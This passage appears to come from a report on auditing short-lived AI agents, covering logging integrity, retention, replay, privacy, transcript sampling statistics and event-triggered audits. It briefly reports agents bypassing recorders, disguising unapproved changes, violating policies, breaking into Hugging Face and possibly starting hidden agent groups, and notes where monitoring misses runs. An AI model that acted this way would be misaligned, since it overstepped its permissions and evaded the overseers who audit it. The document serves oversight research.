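Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies this to the complete record of an agent's session and adds a timestamp from a trusted service. However, an operator that controls the private key can also sign forged entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if the operator runs an append-only log, the auditor still has to trust the operator. Signing an old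 log just before an audit proves even less, because the signature can reveal only changes made after that date.

These protections correspond to the levels on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale, which runs from no protection to append-only logs, then hash chains, and finally signatures. A log can score high on this scale and still be incomplete.

Suppose the agent had changed the account through a route that bypassed the recorder, so the recorder never wrote entry 2. The log would contain only the sub-agent's report and the end of the run, and the end-of-run entry would correctly contain a3f1. Every hash and signature would be valid, and the auditor's copy of the final hash would match. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

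In *HANSARD*, each recorder numbers the events on its own channel, so a jump from 17 to 19 shows that an entry is missing. Numbering can't reveal an action that never reached a recorder. To find one, the auditor has to start from another system's log, as when checking the registry, and look for actions missing from the agent's log, such as a change the payment system recorded at 14:10.

### Retention as extra life

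Keeping a record after an instance ends has the same effect on an audit as keeping the instance alive. If an instance runs for a time *L* and the operator keeps its record for a *retention period* *R*, someone can review it for *L* + *R*. With an audit every *T* days, the chance that one falls within that time is min(1, (*L* + *R*)/*T*). For the ten-minute agent, a retention period of even a few hours adds far more to this chance than *L* does.

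| Record kept for | Annual audit | Audit every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 1 in 52,560 | 1 in 12,960 |
| One day | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 30 days | 8% | 33% |
| Six months | 50% | 100% |
| One year | 100% | 100% |

If logs are kept for 30 days, an agent that runs for ten minutes has about the same chance of being reviewed as one that runs for thirty days and leaves no record. The firm that starts 10,000 agents a day would run about 3.65 million in a year, and an annual auditor would find records for only the most recent 300,000. Even the six months of retention that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems covers only half the time between annual audits.

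The surviving 8% also do not represent the rest, because they all come from the last thirty days. If the audit is always on 31 December, auditors cannot find a March breach in these records, and a company that knows the date needs to behave well only in December.

Records keep expiring during the audit. If the audit takes six weeks and the operator deletes records after 30 days, nothing from before the auditor's arrival will remain by the end. The auditor should make a request to suspend deletion by the first day, ideally when agreeing on the audit date with the operator. Without a suspension, the operator would need to keep records for about 13 or 14 months for an annual audit to cover every run.

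An auditor can check a rule that depends on several records only while all of them exist. The wholesaler might keep its registry for two years, payment changes for one year and approvals for 30 days. After 30 days, the auditor could still see that an agent had changed an account, but not whether a person had approved the change. Operators often choose storage periods one system at a time, so this could easily happen by accident.

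Storage cost is rarely a strong reason to delete the main fields. Entries in Bindschaedler and colleagues' full design were 512 bytes each. If each of the larger firm's 900,000 quarterly runs had twenty entries, the log for a quarter would take up about nine gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Full transcripts can be far larger, since they may include every document the agent read.

### Declaring records before the inspector comes

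Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty at plants that enrich uranium or make reactor fuel, where material can arrive and leave between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, addresses this by combining "mailbox" declarations with random inspections at short notice.

The plant's operator regularly enters a declaration of what it has received and produced into a secure system, the mailbox, and can't change it later. It then keeps the declared items on site for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive with little warning, open the mailbox and measure some of the items. The operator must declare them before it knows whether anyone will check, so it can't adjust its account to suit an inspection.

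Every evening, an agent operator could send the auditor a hash covering the identifiers and transcripts of all the instances that ended that day, and keep the transcripts for 30 days. The auditor would visit on random dates and ask for some of the transcripts. If the operator had altered or removed a transcript after sending the hash, the hashes would no longer match.

One random visit a year would still find only about 8% of the year's runs on file. But every run would have about the same chance of review, whether it took place in March or December, and the operator wouldn't know which month to prepare for. If the auditor makes *n* visits on independently chosen days, the chance that a short run is on file for at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − *R*/365)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *R* is the retention period in days. With 30-day retention, four visits a year would give a 29% chance and twelve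 would give 64%. The operator could therefore delete personal data after a month and still face a real chance of review for everything it does.

The comparison is limited because an inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium and check the result against the declaration, whereas an ended agent leaves only its record and its effects on other systems. If the recorder missed the change of account, the evening's hash would commit the wholesaler to an incomplete transcript. The auditor would still need to compare some of the declared runs with the payment system's log.

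### Re-running an agent that has ended

If the transcript is incomplete, an auditor might want to start the agent again with the same task and watch what it does. For a fair test, the wholesaler would have to restore:

- the exact version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn since August
- the agent's instructions, tools and settings on 18 August
- any memory that the agent could read when it started
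- the ledger, mail archive and payment system as they were at 14:02

Most companies could manage the second item if they kept old versions. The last item is the hardest because few companies can restore several databases to the same minute six weeks later. The test must also run on an isolated copy, or the agent might change the supplier's real account again.

An approximate reconstruction can be misleading. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that running a tool again on changed data tests something different from running the agent with the tool's original response. If someone deleted the forged email in early September, the agent wouldn't find it in a new run and might behave perfectly.

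The result can differ even if everything is restored. Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, though some recent models don't let users set the temperature. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models still vary at zero because computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits. On a shared server, this order depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything afterwards builds on that choice. A model that ran locally with a fixed random seed and handled one request at a time gave exactly the same results when run again.

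*Chronicle* (2026), which turns recorded failures into tests for agent software, adds that retries can change how often a step runs. Agents seldom take the same path twice. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three scenarios 25 times each with their prototype. A research assistant produced 22 different sequences of steps, while emergency response and supply chain systems each produced 25.

*Replay* avoids this variation by reusing stored responses instead of calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores every response from the model and the tools, then returns the stored response when the surrounding software makes the same request during a replay. *Chronicle* used stored responses to reproduce six recorded failures identically 20 times each, without calling a model. The wholesaler could use replay to find the fault that let the agent change an account after the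 rule had referred the change to a person, and then test a repair. But replay can't show that the record is true, because it would also reproduce a forged response.

Repeated new runs can still provide some evidence about causes. Suppose the auditor runs the agent 50 times from 14:07 with the email and 50 times without it. If the agent changes the account in 45 of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it, the email probably caused the change on 18 August. These results show how the agent tends to behave, but only the original record can establish what it did that afternoon. *Causal Agent Replay* similarly reports how often a repeated run chooses the same action and does not claim to reproduce the original.

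### The privacy objection

A transcript of the invoice run would contain the clerk's name, correspondence with the supplier and anything else the search of the mail archive returned. A recruitment agent's transcript would contain whole CVs. Keeping millions of such transcripts for a year creates a store of personal and confidential data that thieves could steal or managers could use to watch their staff.

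European data protection law also requires *data minimisation*, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The chance that an auditor might want them one day is a weak reason to keep every email an agent has read. A specific rule, such as the one on bank details, is a better reason to keep the fields it depends on.

Some companies sign *zero-retention* contracts, under which a model provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after responding. These contracts protect trade secrets and client data, but the provider will have no transcript to give an auditor. The company can usually keep its own copy, because the contract only limits what the provider stores. If the company has promised its clients that it won't keep their data either, there may be no transcript at all.

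Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with data minimisation, and say they haven't established which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit. There are at least three partial answers.

The simplest option is *tiered retention*, which keeps different parts of the record for different periods. The wholesaler could keep registry entries, actions and approvals for 14 months, but delete full transcripts after 90 days unless someone has flagged the run. An auditor in the tenth month could then establish that an agent had changed an account without approval. But the email that led to the change would have been deleted, so the auditor might never learn whether the cause was fraud or a software fault. Luo and Leon-Garcia similarly suggest limiting retention and keeping summaries in place of full content.

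They also suggest *redaction*, or removing sensitive details before storage, but this can destroy the evidence needed to check a rule. If the wholesaler blanks out all account numbers, an auditor can't compare the number that a person approved with the number that the agent entered. A better method is to replace each number with a code computed with a secret key, so that the same number always gives the same code. An ordinary hash would be too weak, because someone could hash every possible account number and look for a match.

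The third answer is *sealed access*, in which the operator encrypts the content and unlocks only what an auditor needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The hash chain contains only hashes of the content, so the auditor can verify the whole chain without reading the other 997 events.

This arrangement also makes deletion easier. If the operator destroys the right keys, the content becomes unreadable but the chain remains valid. Deleting one event's key isn't enough, because the system can recalculate it from the batch key. For the same reason, anyone who obtains the batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read every event in that batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European law. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining data reveals.

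Sealed records need a reliable keyholder. If the wholesaler loses the only copy of a key, the auditor is no better off than if the wholesaler had deleted the log, and may be unable to tell whether the loss was an accident. Leaving a second copy of the key with a lawyer or another trusted outsider would reduce that risk, but it would also give a thief a second place to steal it from.

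## Sampling ended instances for review

Suppose the firm that starts 10,000 agents a day has a complete registry and has kept every transcript from the quarter, about 900,000. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years for one person working full time, so the auditor has to read a sample and work out what it implies about the rest.

### How many transcripts to read

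The simplest method is to list every instance that ended in the quarter and let a computer pick some at random, each with the same chance. This avoids the length bias of a snapshot, which over-represents long-running instances. Instances still running on the last day will appear on the list for the quarter in which they end.

Suppose a share *p* of the instances broke a rule. A randomly chosen transcript is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this probability to be 5% or less, which gives:

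*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If one instance in 1,000 had broken the rule, a sample of about 3,000 instances would contain at least one violation 95% of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero.

| Rate to rule out | Violations in 900,000 runs | Transcripts to read | With a reviewer who catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 300 | 430 |
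| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 3,000 | 4,280 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 30,000 | 42,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 300,000 | 428,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same sample sizes for tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Smaller samples can easily miss rare misbehavior. For example, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 trials would pass a test of 520 trials 59% of the time.

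An auditor who has already read *n* clean transcripts can use the formula in reverse to find an upper limit on the rate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives this limit at 95% confidence as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The size of the firm hardly affects these numbers. The formula allows for drawing the same transcript twice, which the auditor wouldn't do. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a method for estimating counts from samples of documents, explains that this makes the limit slightly too cautious. The difference matters only when the sample is a large share of all runs. If nine of the 900,000 runs broke the rule, the auditor would need about 255,000 reviews, instead of the 300,000 in the table, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

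The auditor should fix the sample size and the pass mark before starting. If one violation turns up, the auditor needs a sample of about 4,740 transcripts with no other violations to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000. An auditor who plans to read 3,000 transcripts, finds a violation and keeps reading until the figures look acceptable no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

Samples can be far larger when software reads them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To predict how a new model would behave, they had it write the next reply at random points in past conversations. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur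 in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. By the formula above, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 clean conversations.

The predictions could be badly wrong. One kind of misbehaviour occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 in real use of GPT-5.4, but only 1.7 times per 100,000 in the simulation. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which is another reason for an auditor to prefer original records to re-runs. The study also excluded business accounts, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so an auditor can learn little from its rates about the kind of agents the firm runs.

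### Reviewers who miss violations

A reviewer who catches 70% of violations will find them at a rate of 0.7*p*, so the auditor has to use 0.7*p* in the formula, which is why the table gives 4,280 transcripts instead of 3,000. Two people reading each transcript would together catch 91% if they missed violations independently, but this would take about 6,580 readings. If the only aim is to rule out a rate, it takes less reading to have one person review more transcripts.

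The auditor can measure the catch rate by slipping transcripts with known violations into the reviewer's pile. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%. A cautious auditor would assume 60% and read about 5,000 transcripts.

An ordinary random sample is a poor test of a reviewer when violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used a random sample of 200 runs to check an automated judge. Three people independently labelled each run for four kinds of misbehaviour, including unauthorised changes to the agent's environment, and the majority decided each label. This can work in a benchmark where misbehaviour is common. If only one run in 1,000 broke a rule, a sample of 200 would have an 82% chance of containing no violations, and then it couldn't test whether the judge can spot one.

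*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to combine a cheap automated judge with more reliable labels. Its simulations used 5,001 sessions from SWE-Chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions from public software projects. In the simulations, an evaluator drew sessions at random until they could show that the chance of seeing a new kind of failure was below 10%. This took an average of 3,045 sessions when every session had a reliable label.

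In one variant, the judge labelled every session, and the evaluator used reliable labels for a random subset to correct the judge's errors. This took only 896 reliable labels, but the evaluator had to draw 8,943 sessions. The correction works only if every real failure has some chance of being checked, even in sessions the judge labelled clean. The "reliable" labels also came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much time human reviewers would save.

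Software grouped the failures in these sessions into 538 kinds. After about 3,000 sessions, the evaluator could be confident only that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind. Statisticians often estimate this chance with the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of items examined. If 12 kinds of violation each appeared exactly once in 3,000 transcripts, the next transcript would have about a 0.4% chance of containing a new one. Li and colleagues designed their upper limit on this chance to stay valid even if the evaluator checks it after every session and stops once it is low enough.

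### Reading more of the risky runs

With a simple random sample, the auditor spends most of their time on runs that could do little harm. Suppose a firm ended 100,000 instances in a quarter, and 1,000 of them had permission to move money. The auditor could instead read half of those 1,000 and 1% of the rest.

| Group | Instances | Transcripts read | Violations found | Each one counts as | Estimated violations |
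|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Others | 99,000 | 990 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,490 | 7 | | 210 |

The auditor found seven violations in 1,490 transcripts, or 0.47%. This overstates the firm's overall rate because high-risk instances make up a third of the sample but only 1% of all instances. To correct for this, the auditor divides each violation by its transcript's chance of being selected. High-risk transcripts had a 50% chance, so each violation in them counts as two, while the rest had a 1% chance, so each violation in them counts as 100. The estimate is 210 violations, or 0.21% of all instances.

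The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* estimates the total by summing *y*/π over the sample, in the notation of Bonnéry and colleagues. Here *y* is the value for an instance (1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), and π is that instance's chance of selection.

The estimate is unbiased but not very precise. It depends mostly on the two violations found among the lower-risk runs, and a third violation there would have raised it by 100. Its standard error is about 140 violations, compared with about 120 for a simple random sample of the same size. In return, the auditor learns much more about the runs that can move money. A simple random sample would contain only about 15 high-risk runs and would have an 86% chance of missing all ten high-risk violations.

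The correction fails for any instance that had no chance of selection. An auditor who reads only high-risk runs can't estimate violations among the rest, where someone may have hidden them. Li and colleagues suggest mixing a targeted sample with a random one. If the auditor draws a fifth of the sample at random from the whole population, every instance has at least a fifth of the chance it would have had in a simple random sample of the same size.

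AI developers already use risk in this way for their own monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes systems that monitor the highest-risk categories of internal agent traffic more heavily and pass tens of cases a week to people. Those cases are useful leads, but automated systems picked them because they looked suspicious. An auditor can't use them to estimate how often the remaining runs break rules unless the auditor knows each transcript's chance of being selected.

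### Agents that start together

Agents often belong to families, each made up of a parent and the sub-agents it starts. A parent might start nineteen sub-agents with the same instructions, and if those instructions are wrong, all twenty agents may break the same rule. If an auditor picks 150 such families at random and reads every transcript, the resulting 3,000 transcripts contain less information than 3,000 that each came from a different family.

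Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of instances in each family and ρ is the correlation between them. A ρ of 0 means that instances in a family behave independently, and a ρ of 1 means that they all behave alike. With families of twenty and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 3,000 reviews give about as much information as 286 independent ones. If the reviews find no problems, auditors can then rule out a problem rate above about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000.

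Kaur warns that using this reduced number in the sample-size formula gives only an approximation, and prefers a model in which the violation rate varies between groups. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 1 in 180, which is better than 1 in 100 but still far from 1 in 1,000. A clean sample contains no violations to compare, so the auditor can't estimate the correlation from it and has to take a figure from earlier audits or assume a high one.

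Drawing individual instances largely avoids the problem. If all 900,000 instances came in families of twenty, a random sample of 3,000 would include members of about 2,900 families. Taking every hundredth entry in the registry could still produce a skewed sample. If the registry listed the families one after another, with the parent first, the auditor would always select the same position in a family, and the sample might consist entirely of parents or contain none.

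The auditor should read whole families when one transcript isn't enough to decide whether the agents broke a rule. Suppose any payment above $1,000 needs a person's approval, and twenty sub-agents each pay $900 to the same supplier. Each transcript looks harmless, but together the agents have moved $18,000 without approval. The auditor then has to count families instead of transcripts, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires reading about 3,000 families, or 60,000 transcripts if each family has twenty members.

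For most other rules, the auditor can read one instance first and turn to its relatives only if something looks wrong. In the wholesaler's case, the parent's transcript would show the change of bank details, and the sub-agent's would show how it found the email. The extra reading helps explain a violation, but any further violations it reveals shouldn't count towards the estimated rate, because the auditor went looking for them.

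An auditor who selects families by drawing instances also has to correct for family size. A family of twenty instances is twenty times as likely to be selected as an agent that worked alone, so the auditor should weight each family by the inverse of its size.

Published figures don't always make the unit clear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. An audit report that gives a count of four violations should state whether it counts instances or families.

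### When the operator has already sampled

An auditor can sample only records that still exist, and performance-monitoring software often keeps only a small share of its records to save money. This software records each request or run as a *trace*, made up of steps called *spans*. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two ways to decide which traces to keep.

With *head sampling*, the system decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts, usually based on its identifier and a fixed percentage. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, explains that OpenTelemetry doesn't create spans for the traces it leaves out, so they can't be recovered later. For most deployments, OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends a setting that keeps or drops each child span along with its parent. This prevents partial traces, but a sub-agent's record is then missing whenever its parent's is. If the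 wholesaler kept 10% of traces this way, there would be a 90% chance that it had no trace of either the invoice agent or its sub-agent.

An auditor could still estimate how common violations were. At a 10% sampling rate, the firm with 900,000 runs would have about 90,000 randomly chosen traces, more than enough for a sample of 3,000. But the auditor couldn't investigate a particular run if it was among the roughly 810,000 the firm never recorded. Because a run's identifier determines whether its trace is recorded, anyone who can choose the identifier may also be able to keep the run out of the record.

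According to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default, so if a system keeps fewer, someone must have changed the setting. The auditor can ask who changed it and when.

*Tail sampling* decides whether to keep a trace after all or most of its spans have arrived. An operator can then keep every trace with an error, every unusually slow one and a small share of the rest. This is very useful for finding faults, but an agent can break a rule without causing an error or a delay. The wholesaler's agent finished normally, so a policy of keeping only errors and slow runs would probably have discarded its trace.

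*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study in which web agents had to follow a written policy while managing code repositories and online shops. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. The rate may be quite different in ordinary use, but success is poor evidence that an agent followed the rules.

Suppose 900 successful runs broke a rule and the firm kept 1% of successful traces. About nine of the 900 would remain, and the auditor could count each as a hundred. This works only if the software recorded the percentage it actually kept. According to OpenTelemetry, an overloaded tail sampler may switch to a simpler method, so the true percentage could differ from 1% at the busiest times. If the firm kept no successful traces, the auditor could not make this estimate.

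OpenTelemetry also states that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately. This is true of a measurement every run has, such as response time. But if nine of the 900,000 runs broke a rule, a 1% sample has a 91% chance of containing none of them.

Operators can keep monitoring affordable and still have a complete record. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data, unless the operator can send the unsampled traces to low-cost storage. An operator could use a small sample for its performance charts and keep the rest for the auditor.

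Some runs may be missing from a sample because monitoring never recorded them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found in a pilot assessment at Anthropic that internal monitoring missed every call made by sub-agents and didn't cover traffic outside Claude Code. A sample of any size drawn from that monitoring data would contain no sub-agents.

### Rules from financial auditing

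Financial auditors have long relied on samples. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, and its standard *AS 2315* covers sampling. To test a control, such as a required approval, the auditor first decides what failure rate would be tolerable. In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and a sample of 60 with no failures is enough to accept the control. This agrees with the formula above, since a sample of 60 would have no failures only 4.6% of the time if the true failure rate were 5%.

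At the firm with 900,000 runs, a rate just below 5% would mean almost 45,000 violations. Financial auditors can accept such a rate because a missing approval doesn't necessarily make a payment wrong and they usually have other evidence about the accounts. An auditor of agents that can change bank details would probably want a much lower limit, so it would be a mistake to copy the sample of 60 without reconsidering the 5%.

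If an auditor can't examine a selected item and has no suitable alternative test, the PCAOB ordinarily requires the auditor to count it as a failure. This rule removes an operator's incentive to lose an awkward transcript, but it requires almost perfect record-keeping when the tolerable rate is low. If 1% of the firm's transcripts were missing, a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them, far too many to support a claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 broke the rule.

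The auditor should ideally sample from the whole period under review. A sample of agent runs from July wouldn't reveal a fault introduced by an August update.

The standard also covers the risk of mistakes by the auditor, such as missing a problem in a document they have read. In the version that applies until 15 December 2026, the PCAOB says good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for people reading thousands of agent transcripts, so measuring what share of problems they catch would be safer.

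The auditor must consider the cause of each failure as well as the number of failures. An agent that skipped an approval because of a software fault and one that disguised an unapproved change count equally toward the estimated failure rate. But the disguised change should also make the auditor doubt other records and would justify a wider investigation.

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to sample only from the rest. The wholesaler's auditor could check every run that changed bank details in the quarter and sample the other runs.

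### Looking for a single catastrophic run

Suppose only one of the firm's 900,000 runs copied the entire customer database to an outside address. A random sample of 3,000 runs has a 1 in 300 chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 855,000 transcripts. If the reviewer catches 70% of violations, reading every transcript once would give at most a 70% chance of finding it.

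A sample with no violations puts an upper bound on how often violations occur, but not on how much damage they do. After 3,000 clean reviews, there could still be almost 900 violations in the quarter, any of which might be catastrophic. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can cause unlimited damage.

The auditor can do better by identifying in advance which instances could have caused the disaster. If only 2,000 instances had permission to export the database, one person could read all their transcripts in about two months. But that group wouldn't include an agent that used a borrowed credential to reach the database. If the auditor read 1% of the other transcripts, they would have a 99% chance of missing that agent.

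## Audits triggered by events

A random sample of 3,000 runs would probably miss a single run that copied a customer database. But a customer complaint or an unusually large transfer in a network log could trigger an audit.

In the wholesaler's case, the supplier might call on 10 September to ask why nobody has paid its invoice. When the clerk records the missing payment, this triggers an audit, and software immediately stops deleting records that could be relevant. The auditor then decides which instances, parents and dates to examine, and draws the evidence from the preserved records. Finally, a reviewer who has no part in running the agents reports what happened and what could not be determined from the records.

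The scope should extend beyond one run. The auditor would find the change on 18 August through the payment system and identify the agent and its sub-agent from the registry, but other instances may have read the same forged email or made the same mistake. If the deployment gained permission to edit bank details on 3 August, the auditor should include every instance that has used that permission since. The auditor should also write the scope down before reading any transcripts, so that nobody can quietly narrow it after an awkward discovery.

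A trigger is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish fault. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may do something bad for a benign reason, and that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. For example, an agent may have tried to get approval and received a false confirmation from a faulty tool.

### Why the deletion stop comes first

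If the wholesaler deletes transcripts after 30 days, the 18 August transcript will be gone on 17 September, a week after the supplier's call. The accounts department might spend that week checking with the bank before anyone thinks to tell the people who manage the logs.

A run's record survives only if deletion stops before the retention period ends. Here the trigger came 23 days after the run ended and the retention period is 30 days, so the wholesaler has less than seven days to stop deletion. The firm that starts 10,000 agents a day would lose another 10,000 transcripts with each further day of delay.

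Software can cut *H* to seconds but can't shorten *D*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A company that kept records for only seven days would have begun to lose those of the break-in by then.

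An agent's temporary files usually disappear much sooner, when its environment does. If someone takes ten minutes to read an alert, any ten-minute agent that was running when the alert arrived will have finished, and it will be too late to save its files. The stop on deletion therefore has to be automatic and cover temporary storage as well as logs. It also has to reach every system that holds part of the evidence, including the mail archive and the approvals database. The model provider may hold records too, but the wholesaler can't stop their deletion unless its contract provides for this.

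It is safer to preserve too much at first and release the excess once the auditor has set the audit's scope. To protect personal data, each stop on deletion could lapse after 14 days unless a reviewer renews it. The people who run the agents shouldn't be able to lift a stop.

### Who can see the trigger

The operator, the people its agents affect and the model provider each see different events.

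| Event | Who sees it first | How the auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, tool or permission | Operator | Automatic notice when the deployment changes |
| Jump in the number of instances | Operator | Regular counts from the registry |
| Missing payment or other harm | Supplier, customer or bank | Complaints copied to the auditor |
| Concealed problem | Employee | Protected reporting channel |
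| Change behind an existing model name | Provider | Provider's announcements and repeated tests |

Internal changes are valuable triggers because they can come before any harm. A review of the new permission on 3 August could have revealed the missing approval check 15 days before the agent read the forged email, while the supplier's complaint came 23 days after the agent read it. A jump in the instance count can also be an early warning, for example if a faulty parent keeps starting sub-agents. But a growing firm will need to compare the count with its expected growth, or normal growth will keep triggering audits.

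Complaints can reveal problems that the operator doesn't measure. But they depend on someone noticing the harm and knowing where to report it, and an agent could secretly copy a customer list without giving anyone a reason to complain.

### When the provider changes the model

The wholesaler's agent could change even if the wholesaler left its deployment untouched. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit of a provider's model stays accurate. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Each comparison used the same pitch but varied the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

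Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. An advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names had disappeared. Together, the nine effects had changed more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.005), although no single change passed the study's strictest test. A repeat five weeks later detected no difference, which suggests the changes over the year were more than ordinary variation between runs.

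Facchini's prompts were identical, so they can't explain the change. But the 2025 responses didn't record which model had answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to confirm it. The study therefore shows that responses under the same model name changed, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The models' successors also showed different patterns of bias. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in the amount fell to about €9,000, but the gap in the funding rate rose to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone. Three of the four successors, including DeepSeek's, were tested a year after the models they replaced, so the passage of time may explain part of the difference.

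The preference for elite founders appeared in all 16 runs of the basic pitch and, in a wider test, in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. An old audit could therefore correctly identify a bias but be wrong about its size or where it appears.

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documents of the five providers and a hosting company. Notice periods before a model's retirement ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice but gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in its changelog, but the responses didn't show it.

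From these findings, Facchini derives four routines for organisations that use such models:

- Use a fixed model version where possible, and record which model answered each request.
- Start a new audit after a retirement notice, an announced redirect or a changed *fingerprint*, a code that identifies the system serving the model.
- Test both the decision and the amount, because a bias can move between them.
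- Keep the test prompts, their version and the scoring rules, so that a change in the test can't pass for a change in the model.

For the wholesaler, the equivalent of the third routine would be to test whether an agent asks for approval as well as whether it enters the right account. Recording the model's name won't reveal every change in its behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite founders an advantage of 0.71 standard deviations in September and 0.88 in October, although the recorded name was the same. Facchini repeated the test only once, so the difference could be ordinary variation.

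The study covers one task in which models answered a single prompt without tools. It gives good reason not to treat an unchanged model name as evidence that the model is unchanged, but it can't show how often a change would make an agent break a rule. The wholesaler could learn more by giving its agent the same test invoices, some with forged emails, every day in an isolated copy of its systems.

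### Three audit speeds and live certification

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. Events such as training runs, model releases and incidents would trigger separate reviews. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, including software settings and the behaviour of models in use.

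A review triggered by a model's public release comes too late for agents that the developer already uses internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents that would run without human knowledge. The start of internal use would be a better trigger for reviewing that risk.

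Brundage and colleagues would also replace the fixed certificate with *live certification*. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and how the company deploys the system. If one changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. A certificate for the wholesaler's agent might require model version 12 and a working approval check. Turning off the check would suspend the certificate the same day, even if the next scheduled audit were eleven months away.

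Other industries already do something similar. In aviation, a company has to apply to amend its certificate if changes to its organisation or activities mean it no longer meets the requirements. But AI systems can change far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification.

Without an agreed threshold for starting a review, live certification could become unworkable. If a certificate had ten conditions and each changed every 100 days, there would be a change every ten days on average. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a triggered review takes six to eight weeks. If every change triggered a review, at least four would usually be under way and the certificate would almost never be fully valid. One solution is to rerun automated tests after every change and start a full review only if the results differ enough, but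 this also requires a threshold.

### How many false alarms to accept

Some triggers don't need statistics. Changing bank details without approval breaks the wholesaler's rule, so a single case is enough to start a review. Other measures, such as the number of tool calls that a safety check blocks, vary from day to day even when nothing is wrong.

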